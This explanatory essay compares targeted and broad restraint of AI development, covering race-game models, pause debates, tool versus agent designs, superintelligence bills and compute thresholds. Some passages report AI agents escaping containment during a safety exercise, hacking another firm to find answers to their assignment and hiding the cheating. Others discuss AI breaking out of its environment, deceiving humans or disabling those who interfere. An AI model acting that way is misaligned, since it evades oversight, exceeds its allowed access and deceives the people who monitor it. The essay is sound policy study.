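# Should AI restraint target specific dangerous systems or slow AI progress overall?

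## What Katja Grace argued and what targeted restraint means

Targeted restraint limits a defined class of artificial intelligence (AI) systems or activities and lets the rest of the field advance. Broad restraint aims to slow or halt AI progress in general, including work that nobody has shown to be dangerous in itself. A third approach regulates only how people use AI, not how they develop it. Politicians sometimes combine these approaches. For example, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which appeared on the forum topic page *AI moratorium* in September 2026, would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

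Anyone who wants a targeted limit has to say which systems it covers, and much of the debate's vocabulary comes from attempts to do so. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as reading medical scans. Agentic AI pursues goals by planning and acting over many steps with little human direction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds humans across most of those tasks, though definitions vary among laws and campaigns. Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time, so which systems count keeps changing.

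Other lines depend on how developers build and test a system. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to pause or add safeguards if a model shows a named dangerous capability. Some proposals single out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

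### Three ways of slowing down

For years, most people who feared extinction from AI tried to make powerful systems safe and hardly considered slowing their development. Katja Grace (2022) called this an error in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay published by the research group AI Impacts. Grace argued that slowing down is probably worth trying and that people had dismissed it without much thought.

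Grace counts three things as slowing dangerous AI. The first is slower progress in general, for example because funding falls across the whole field. The second is a shift of effort away from riskier work, as would happen if worry about very large models moved researchers and money to other projects. The third is a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some systems might mean forever. In the terms above, the first is broad restraint and the third is targeted restraint. Grace defends all three and does not favor targeted restraint over the others.

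Grace's case that restraint is feasible rests largely on precedent. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Geneticists organised a moratorium on early recombinant DNA research. Countries barely pursue human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. Most of Grace's examples are particular products and experiments inside fields that otherwise carried on, so they support targeted restraint better than a general halt. A forum essay, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, emphasizes this difference. It argues that if AI comes to drive nearly all economic growth, pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880, which would in practice have paused most other technologies too.

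One passage in Grace's essay favors some kinds of AI over others, while another accepts slowing AI with poorly targeted rules. Some people fear that slower AI would deprive their own generation of longer and healthier lives. Grace replies that narrow AI already looks able to help a good deal with medicine, and that anti-aging research might even gain if effort went into medical systems over "agentic scheming gods". Under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment", Grace considers the worry that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules, and is mostly untroubled by it, because it takes far less understanding to mess up a car than to make it run well. Grace argues that clumsy rules are enough if the aim is only to slow a broad area of activity, and tentatively expects even poorly aimed efforts to slow AI on net.

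The passages address different worries and do not contradict each other. But a policy based on the argument about clumsy rules could easily undermine the hope about medicine. A regulator who cannot tell an agentic system from a scan reader will slow both, and Grace's strep A example shows the harm badly aimed caution can do. The argument establishes that blunt rules slow things down, but it leaves open whether they slow dangerous things more than useful ones, or more than safety research.

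### The race game

The usual objection to slowing down is that someone less careful will build advanced AI first. Grace answers with a game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If either player builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both lose 10 units. If only one builds and there is no disaster, that player takes 10 units from the other.

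Grace works through three cases: no chance of disaster (an ordinary arms race), certain disaster (a "suicide race") and even odds. The same rules give the expected payoffs for any probability of disaster *p*. A lone builder loses 1 for building, then gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* or loses 10 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each expects −1 − 10*p*. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10, either to the disaster or to the builder.

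| Payoff to a player who... | Any *p* | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| builds alone | 9 − 20*p* | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| builds, as does the other | −1 − 10*p* | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| abstains while the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| abstains, as does the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other player abstains, building is better only if 9 − 20*p* is above zero, which means *p* is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is better only if −1 − 10*p* is above −10, which means *p* is below 0.9. So a player always builds when *p* is below 0.45, copies the other player when *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, and never builds when *p* is above 0.9. Grace's case of even odds falls in the middle range, and Grace also concludes that a player should copy the other.

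In the middle range, the amount of suspicion needed to set off the race depends on *p*. If a player thinks the other will build with probability *q*, building is the better bet once *q* exceeds 2 − 0.9/*p*. That threshold is 20% at *p* = 0.5 and 87.5% at *p* = 0.8.

This suggests, though Grace does not draw the inference, that restraint should be easier to sustain when it covers only systems with a high *p*. Restraint needs no enforcement when *p* is above 0.9, and a moderate amount of trust is enough when *p* is somewhat lower. A ban that also covers low-risk systems gives every party a constant reason to cheat on those, so someone has to enforce it.

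The inference needs two qualifications. First, the payoffs are made up, as Grace admits, and the result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the disaster means a loss of 1,000 units and the other payoffs stay the same, a lone builder's expected payoff is 9 − 1,010*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds about 0.009. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than losing a race should therefore hold back even from systems with quite small risks, provided the other side does too. Second, players act on the *p* they believe in. A company convinced that its system is safe will behave as it would in an ordinary arms race, whether or not it is right, so a limit on "high-*p* systems" will be self-enforcing only if the parties roughly agree on which systems those are.

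Grace also has a more detailed spreadsheet model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one setting, unaligned AGI brings a 7% chance of doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The opponent puts all its effort into racing and has somewhat worse values. Full investment in safety cuts a player's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, and half of that safety work carries over to the opponent. The player does best by putting everything into safety, even though these conditions seem to favor racing, because getting the likely winner halfway to safe is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace doesn't think much of these models as forecasts, and uses them to show that whether to race is sensitive to details that people leave out when they talk about an arms race.

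### Replies to the essay

*Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, from the discussion site LessWrong, ranks the essay fourth among 168 eligible posts. A later reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, guessed that the essay had been very influential and recalled a large shift in strategy around the time it appeared, when slowing AI became a much more common goal. But the reviewer was uneasy that the arguments that won support for a slowdown were often about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, because those arguments also apply to many technologies that nobody should want to stop.

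Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, complained that Grace's list lumps together cutting compute investment, restraining deployment and moving people into safety work, which are quite different things. He was commenting on *Katja Grace* (peterhartree, 2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared the essay's introduction. He would keep the term "slowing down AI" for reducing the rate at which the world's peak or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. By that definition, much of what Grace defends is ordinary AI policy.

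Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had two substantive objections. The first concerns overhang, which is unused computing power or known methods that could make progress jump when a pause ends. While developers hold back, chips and algorithms keep improving, and a dangerous system becomes cheaper to build. The second is that slowdowns tend to penalize careful developers. If the public demands compute restrictions on "AGI companies", Shah suggested, the rules may bind firms that have AGI safety teams but miss those that scoff at the idea of AGI and call their products powerful tools. Such rules would be poorly targeted because they would cover companies based on how they describe themselves.

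Not everyone in the field accepts the overhang argument. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had used a version of it to defend work on a popular method of training models with human feedback. He argued that if researchers avoided the method, people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would then be faster. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this, arguing that AI progress compounds, so a small speedup early on brings the first lethal system forward by much more than the initial speedup. If many researchers reasoned as Christiano did, it argues, their small speedups would add up to a large one.

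### The 2023 pause debate

In March 2023 some 30,000 people signed a letter asking AI labs to pause the training of AI systems. That September the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on the idea, which its introduction, *AI Pause Debate Week*, describes as a response to the attention the letter had drawn. The participants disagreed about what a pause was, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they roughly agreed that a successful one would ban frontier models, for example those with more training compute than OpenAI's GPT-4, and would leave smaller models alone or put them under a regulator. Such a ban targets specific systems, but its effect is close to that of broad restraint because general progress happens largely at the frontier.

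David Manheim made the most detailed case for a bounded moratorium, which would cover only systems more dangerous than existing ones. Current models would stay available, academics could keep studying them, and developers could build new systems that they had reasonably shown to be low-risk. An international body would sort future models into unacceptable, high-risk and low-risk, and could relax the rules for a type of system as experts became convinced of its safety. As a backstop, Manheim wanted countries to immediately pass laws that would, from 2025, ban any system larger than GPT-4 that this body had not reviewed. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed at a high level, especially about the need to pause large training runs. But the proposal needs a test for which systems are "more dangerous than what exists", and Manheim left most of that to negotiation,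 using size in the meantime.

Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire because alignment research depends on testing ideas on real models, and a pause would confine researchers to GPT-4 or weaker. This point is weaker now, since a pause that began today would leave them with far more capable systems to study. Belrose also expected research to move underground or to laxer countries, and legal labs to find loopholes in the law's definition of "frontier", for instance by building models that have fewer parameters but use them more efficiently.

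Belrose quantified the overhang objection. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years, so a ten-year pause on software alone would end with hardware 16 times better, and a twenty-year pause with hardware 256 times better. If governments lifted the pause suddenly, capabilities would leap, and researchers would have little time to notice and fix problems. Thomas Larsen, whose *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* appears in the forum's list *AI Pause Debate 2023*, shared part of this worry. He thought that a six-month pause would probably just delay scheduled training runs, and that a one-year pause would end in a significant jump in capabilities. But he also noted that impressive models attract the money for the next ones. A pause would interrupt that funding, so even after the jump, AI should be less advanced than it would have been without a pause.

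Overhang is a stronger objection to narrow limits than to broad ones. If a rule stops only the largest training runs, chips and algorithms keep improving while it is in force. A rule that also slows hardware and research lets less of this progress build up. The race game supports limiting only the most dangerous systems because such a limit is easier to sustain, but AI capabilities may jump more suddenly when it ends.

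Matthew Barnett's objection applies to broad restraint in particular. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) divides past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA, and those that became indefinite bans. Barnett thinks that campaigning for a generic pause makes an indefinite one more likely, and that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. Grace had found the fear of a permanent halt so wild that she suspected she was missing some of the reasoning, and the moratoriums that became indefinite bans supply some of it.

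### Carlsmith on capability restraint

Joe Carlsmith revisited Grace's argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He works at Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, but was expressing only his own views. He writes about "capability restraint", meaning the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it.

Carlsmith's example has two countries racing to superintelligence. One of them puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, rushing too looks sensible, since it lowers the risk and gives the winner a world closer to the one it wants. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and a better position afterwards may well not justify that increase. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a game in which two hunters can bring down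 a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the other to leave. The middle range of Grace's game has the same structure, and in both, one side's expectation that the other will defect can cause the other to defect.

In Grace's simple game, disaster is equally likely whether one player builds or two. Carlsmith points out that if the two projects could fail separately, a second racer would add to the risk, and going slow might be the only rational choice for both. He also gives a reason for pessimism, which is that an actor who does not believe in the danger will rush whatever the others do and won't want an agreement.

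A single company can hold back by using its lead to do safety work or by leaving the race, but the first gives it only as much time as the lead and the second leaves its competitors racing. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation and thinks restraint between countries is the hard case. Chips come from a very specific supply chain, which governments can try to control. Algorithms are much harder to monitor, and as they improve, people can do more with any computing power the rules don't cover. He also worries that international control would concentrate power, or that democracies would lose influence to authoritarian states. He concludes that governments and companies should develop the ability to slow AI down now, while continuing technical safety research, and should stay open to finding that the forms of restraint actually available would do more harm than good.

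Carlsmith calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". Green-lighting requires somebody to judge which systems are safe enough, and if an international body did this, its members might need to share algorithms and other secrets. Red-lighting alone postpones that difficulty, but it makes no provision for the alignment research that the halt was meant to allow time for. If the halt is short or some developers evade it, somebody will soon have to decide which systems to allow.

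## Limits defined by what a system can do: agency, generality and superintelligence

One way to decide which AI systems to allow is to look at what they do. The oldest proposal of this kind permits AI that advises people and restricts AI that acts for them.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for advisory AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an early AI safety organization. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. As Karnofsky described them, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. The tool then reports that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought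 a general AI built as a tool could be extremely useful and much less dangerous than an agent, and that the safety organization had neglected the possibility.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded that organization, answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*. Google Maps is safe partly because a driver can judge a route at a glance. A plan for curing a disease or reforming an economy has too many consequences for anyone to read through, so the system has to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it needs a good model of what people care about, and building that model is a large part of the alignment problem the tool was supposed to avoid. A user who cannot check the plan may follow it anyway, in which case the human at the last step adds little safety.

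Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) raises another difficulty, which is that developers may turn tools into agents for both commercial and technical reasons. A person who must approve every step slows the system down, so a firm that removes the person gains an advantage. A system that can act can also choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time, so it learns and reasons better than one that only answers questions. If Gwern is right, a company that obeys a ban on agents gives up quality as well as speed, which makes cheating more tempting.

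The AI market has largely developed as Gwern expected. Developers first trained language models to predict text, then trained them further to complete tasks, and Anthropic and OpenAI now sell their leading models as agents that write and run code. A strict limit on agency today would take away products that people already use at work.

Some supporters of restraint would accept that drawback, and recent events support their case. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating. A model that only answered questions could have suggested such a hack, but a person would have had to carry it out.

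### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and colleagues revived the tool idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could account for the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

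The design starts with how the system treats its data. A statement by a person counts as an event to explain, and its truth is only one possible explanation. If a salesman calls a product safe, perhaps it is safe, or perhaps he wants to sell it. The world model then gives each theory a weight, which is higher if the theory is simple and fits the evidence. Finally, the inference machine averages over the theories:

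P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories about a new drug remain plausible. One has a weight of 0.7 and implies a 1% chance of serious harm, and the other has a weight of 0.3 and implies a 40% chance. A system that used only the likelier theory would estimate the risk of serious harm at 1%. The weighted average of both theories is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%, which is a much stronger reason for caution.

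This procedure doesn't reward the system for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues hope that this removes the motive to deceive, since the system would have no goal of its own that a false answer could serve. They would use the system to speed up research and as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

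The obvious objection is that a predictor in a loop acts as an agent. A user can ask which action would make some goal most likely, have a program carry it out, feed back the result and ask again. The whole arrangement then pursues a goal, even if the predictor has none. An accurate answer could include disabling anyone who might interfere.

Bengio and colleagues know that people could build agents this way. They answer that the goal then comes from outside, so the predictor has no goal of its own that hiding the danger would serve, and a careful user can ask it about harm before acting. This is an advantage over an agent with hidden aims, but it protects only people who ask, and the program that turns a predictor into an agent can be short. In spring 2023, hobbyists built one called AutoGPT around GPT-4 within weeks of the model's release. A law that permits non-agentic models therefore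 has to control what users connect them to, which is much harder than inspecting a few large developers.

### Agency, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes the heaviest restrictions for systems that have high autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. Neither AlphaFold nor a self-driving car comes close to meeting all three conditions. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it is narrow and does not pursue plans. A self-driving car acts autonomously but does little except drive.

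The essay proposes stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of these properties. A system that is strong in one faces rules based mainly on its use. A system that is strong in two must be registered by its developer before training. For a system that is strong in all three, a national authority must approve a safety plan before training starts, and the developer must later show that the risk of major harm stays within a permitted limit.

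All three properties come in degrees, so officials would have to argue over borderline cases. In *Chapter 8* of his essay, Aguirre (2025) deals with this by separating AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage. Powerful general systems, which already exist, belong to the managed group, where he expects gray areas and wants strong institutions to handle them. He would prohibit mainly a runaway to superintelligence, and there he wants definitions "as crisp as possible". The outright ban is the hardest part of this test, the best known of those based on capabilities, and it therefore relies on a different kind of limit, a cap on computing power, which inspectors can count.

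Aguirre offered a shorter formula in September 2026, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes it with approval in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Developers could keep building narrow tools, and also systems they can reasonably expect to fall well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. Systems of "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" would need an independent authority to agree that their alignment, control and oversight are good enough. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and leaves most of the field unrestricted.

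Aguirre's formula also has two weak points. First, "current frontier" could mean the frontier on the day the rule takes effect or the frontier at any later time. If it means the latter, every approval would raise the level that everyone else may approach without approval. Second, the formula exempts narrow tools, a category that the campaign group PauseAI declines to define. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) mention a model for designing medicines that researchers showed could design new biochemical weapons. The formula is aimed at loss of control, so someone worried about weapons would need a further rule.

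### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

The institute itself has changed where it draws the line. Its March 2023 letter asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The Future of Life Institute stressed that this was no ban on AI research in general and affected only the few developers able to train such models. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, it suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. (Some AI ethics scholars objected that the letter dwelt on imagined futures and neglected present harms.)

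The institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only after there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It specifies no date or reference model. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill against new AI data centers, cites both texts in support.

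The later statement's prohibition could last forever, whereas the letter asked for only six months. But the statement forbade something no lab had yet built, so a developer could sign it without giving up anything that year, while the letter would have stopped the labs' next training runs. The statement also leaves open when a lab must stop, because nobody can be sure before a training run what the finished model will be able to do. A regulator that waits for proof of superintelligence would act only after the prohibited system exists.

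ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, tried to solve this problem in *A Narrow Path* (2024) by prohibiting capabilities that would come earlier. It wants to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and sets four conditions:

- No AI systems that improve other AI systems.
- No AI systems able to break out of the environment in which their operators run them.
- No "unbounded" systems, meaning ones whose capabilities and behavior developers cannot reliably limit in advance.
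- Limits on general intelligence, so that no system becomes superhuman at general tasks.

The first two specify abilities that testers can look for. The third calls for developers to provide an argument that nobody yet knows how to make for a large language model, so a strict regulator could use it to refuse almost any frontier system. The fourth relies on licensing and again uses computing power as a proxy for intelligence.

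Lawmakers have since taken up the campaigners' goal. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports US and UK bills to ban superintelligent AI. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act without waiting for another warning.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The US bill shows how these ideas can change in legislation. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23, and the definition of superintelligence changed between those dates.

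*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covered any system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. The introduced bill requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and keeps a version of the disempowerment test, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026).

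The change matters because a system that only matches people is AGI by the usual definition, so the early wording banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. It may also have banned existing products, since the Future of Life Institute was already calling AI systems "human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks" in March 2023. The new wording is narrower but still far broader than the 2025 statement's. Another Senate bill, summarized in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, adds autonomy to the definition and would have the government test for superintelligence.

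| Text | Performance | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Matches or exceeds humans across most domains | Must also run autonomously for long periods and potentially modify itself to evade control |
| Sanders-Casar summary | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Alternatively, could disempower humanity |
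| Sanders-Casar bill as introduced | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | Alternatively, could destroy or disempower humanity |

Besides the permanent ban, the bill includes a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, which Stan reports means systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause's threshold is slightly lower than the one in the 2023 letter. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He is right about small and specialized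 models, but the pause comes close to broad restraint on general-purpose AI.

A third provision may restrict more than either of these. Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) quotes the bill, which defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking past restrictions, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

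Schlangen objects that the sponsors have already said today's models can do some of these things. Their September press release described current AI as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Read literally, the bill would therefore outlaw the leading models at once, and both reckless and deliberate violations could bring criminal penalties. The objection seems right about the text as quoted. It also makes the pause puzzling, because a company could hardly get a charter later for a model that the precursor clause permanently forbids. Under the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect developers to repair some models and keep them. But it would be difficult to remove a model's ability to help with AI research without making it worse at ordinary programming.

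The sponsors base their case for acting early on the companies' record. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done, and that Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged systems that escaped control. It quotes earlier promises by all three companies to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to honor them. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporting statements from an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. The engineer considers existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path.

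Marcus wants an AI agency and would consider a temporary pause lasting years, but he opposed the bill on the day of the announcement. He says a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would guarantee that the US falls behind. He also thinks the sponsors are naive about benchmarks and that authoritarians could exploit their rules. The later change of wording does not solve that problem, because officials would still have to choose which tasks make up "most domains" and which people to compare the system with, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests.

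His point about acting alone is serious. The bill directs the US to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic ban does not depend on them. In Katja Grace's race game, a player whose rival is building should hold back only if the probability of disaster is above 0.9. Making the disaster larger does not lower that threshold, because a disaster caused by the rival hits both players anyway. Joe Carlsmith argued that the threshold does fall if a second project adds its own risk. So the case for a unilateral ban depends more on how much danger American projects add to the danger from other projects than on how terrible superintelligence would be.

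Marcus's complaint that the bill favors hypothetical risks over current ones is weaker, since the sponsors rely heavily on incidents that have happened. He prefers Aguirre's formula because companies could proceed by meeting a high standard, which would give them a reason to pay for safety research, whereas only an act of Congress could lift the ban. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) of September 24 is somewhat stricter than the formula. It calls for every country to require licensing before development and release, and for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement.

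Others object to the whole approach. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argued that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical progress, productivity and lower costs (ITIF, 2026). This is a fair objection to the pause at 10^25 operations, but it does not apply to the narrow medical systems that the bill leaves alone. Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. By November, Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, and Reason reports that he thought it might attract Republicans.

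### What the public supports

Poll results on these proposals vary with the question asked. In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 American adults about the Future of Life Institute's letter and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent said yes and 13% said no. The same spring, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults its own question about a pause on AI research, and estimated that 51% supported one and 25% opposed it.

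More recent surveys ask about superintelligence directly. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favored the fast, largely unregulated development then under way. In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60% favored outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

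Campaign groups commissioned both of the later polls, and all four polls predate the agent escapes of summer 2026. The American figure of 64% also combines people who want proof of safety first with people who want a permanent ban. The first group's view is closer to Aguirre's licensing rule than to the Sanders-Casar ban, so the poll shows broad support for restricting superintelligence, but not that most Americans want a permanent ban.

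## Limits defined by training compute, from legal thresholds to a global halt

Aguirre and ControlAI both start from what an AI system can do, but both end up counting computing operations. A model's training compute, unlike its capabilities, can be predicted before training begins, because it depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies heavily on this advantage. MIRI is the later name of the organization that Karnofsky criticized in 2012. Its researchers would rather limit capabilities directly, but they think a dangerous model might be impossible to contain by the time anyone had tested it.

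Compute also leaves physical traces. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, and most of them depend on three companies. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them, and only ASML builds the machines TSMC uses.

### From model size to chips

A simple rule gives the compute for a typical language model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

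Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

The largest version of Llama 3 that Meta released in April 2024 has roughly 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so its training used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but about six times the limit that MIRI proposes.

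The same arithmetic gives the hardware a run needs. Suppose an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Ten thousand would reach 10^25 in about 29 days. MIRI estimates 730 days for 10^24 on 16 chips, but that assumes the chips always run at their full rated speed, which real training does not achieve.

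### Thresholds that trigger duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or foreseeing that it will be reached, as AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* explains. The developer may still train the model, but must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

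The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A company, whether European or American, can therefore lose access to the EU market, but only after officials have examined its particular model. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025).

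GPT-4 was the first model to cross the threshold, and about 30 had crossed it by 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross it in the following months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

California has tried two versions of a compute rule. The first, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such models down and to withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether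 people would use a model in high-risk settings.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but requires much less. Developers must publish information about new frontier models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law in New York, the RAISE Act, that December. None of these laws forbids training runs, unlike the Sanders-Casar bill, which would do so during its pause, with a threshold of 10^25.

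Newsom is right about small models, since a model that designs toxic molecules can be trained with far less compute than any of these thresholds. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

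### Proposals to stop training

A compute threshold can also mark the point where training must stop. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in 2023. Under their proposal, governments would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute, prepare emergency plans and negotiate an international agency to enforce the cap.

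PauseAI would halt general AI systems until developers can guarantee their safety, which it accepts may never happen. PauseAI (2025) counts a model as general if it has more than 10^12 parameters, is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or is expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. An international agency would also have to approve training runs for smaller models above a suggested cutoff of 1 billion parameters. That cutoff is very low by current standards, so the approval requirement would affect much more research than the ban. Under later text from PauseAI (2026), a large enough coalition of countries could veto the release of even a safe superhuman system.

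PauseAI wants to leave narrow tools alone, including image classifiers for cars and medical diagnosis. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that the group does not define "narrow" because it expects developers to stretch any definition to escape the ban. The drawback is that a medical model large enough to exceed the compute threshold would count as general regardless of what it did.

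The exam score catches some models that the compute count misses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of PauseAI's limit, and scored 90% on MMLU. But using the exam score brings back the original difficulty, because someone has to predict the score before training, which PauseAI concedes is tricky.

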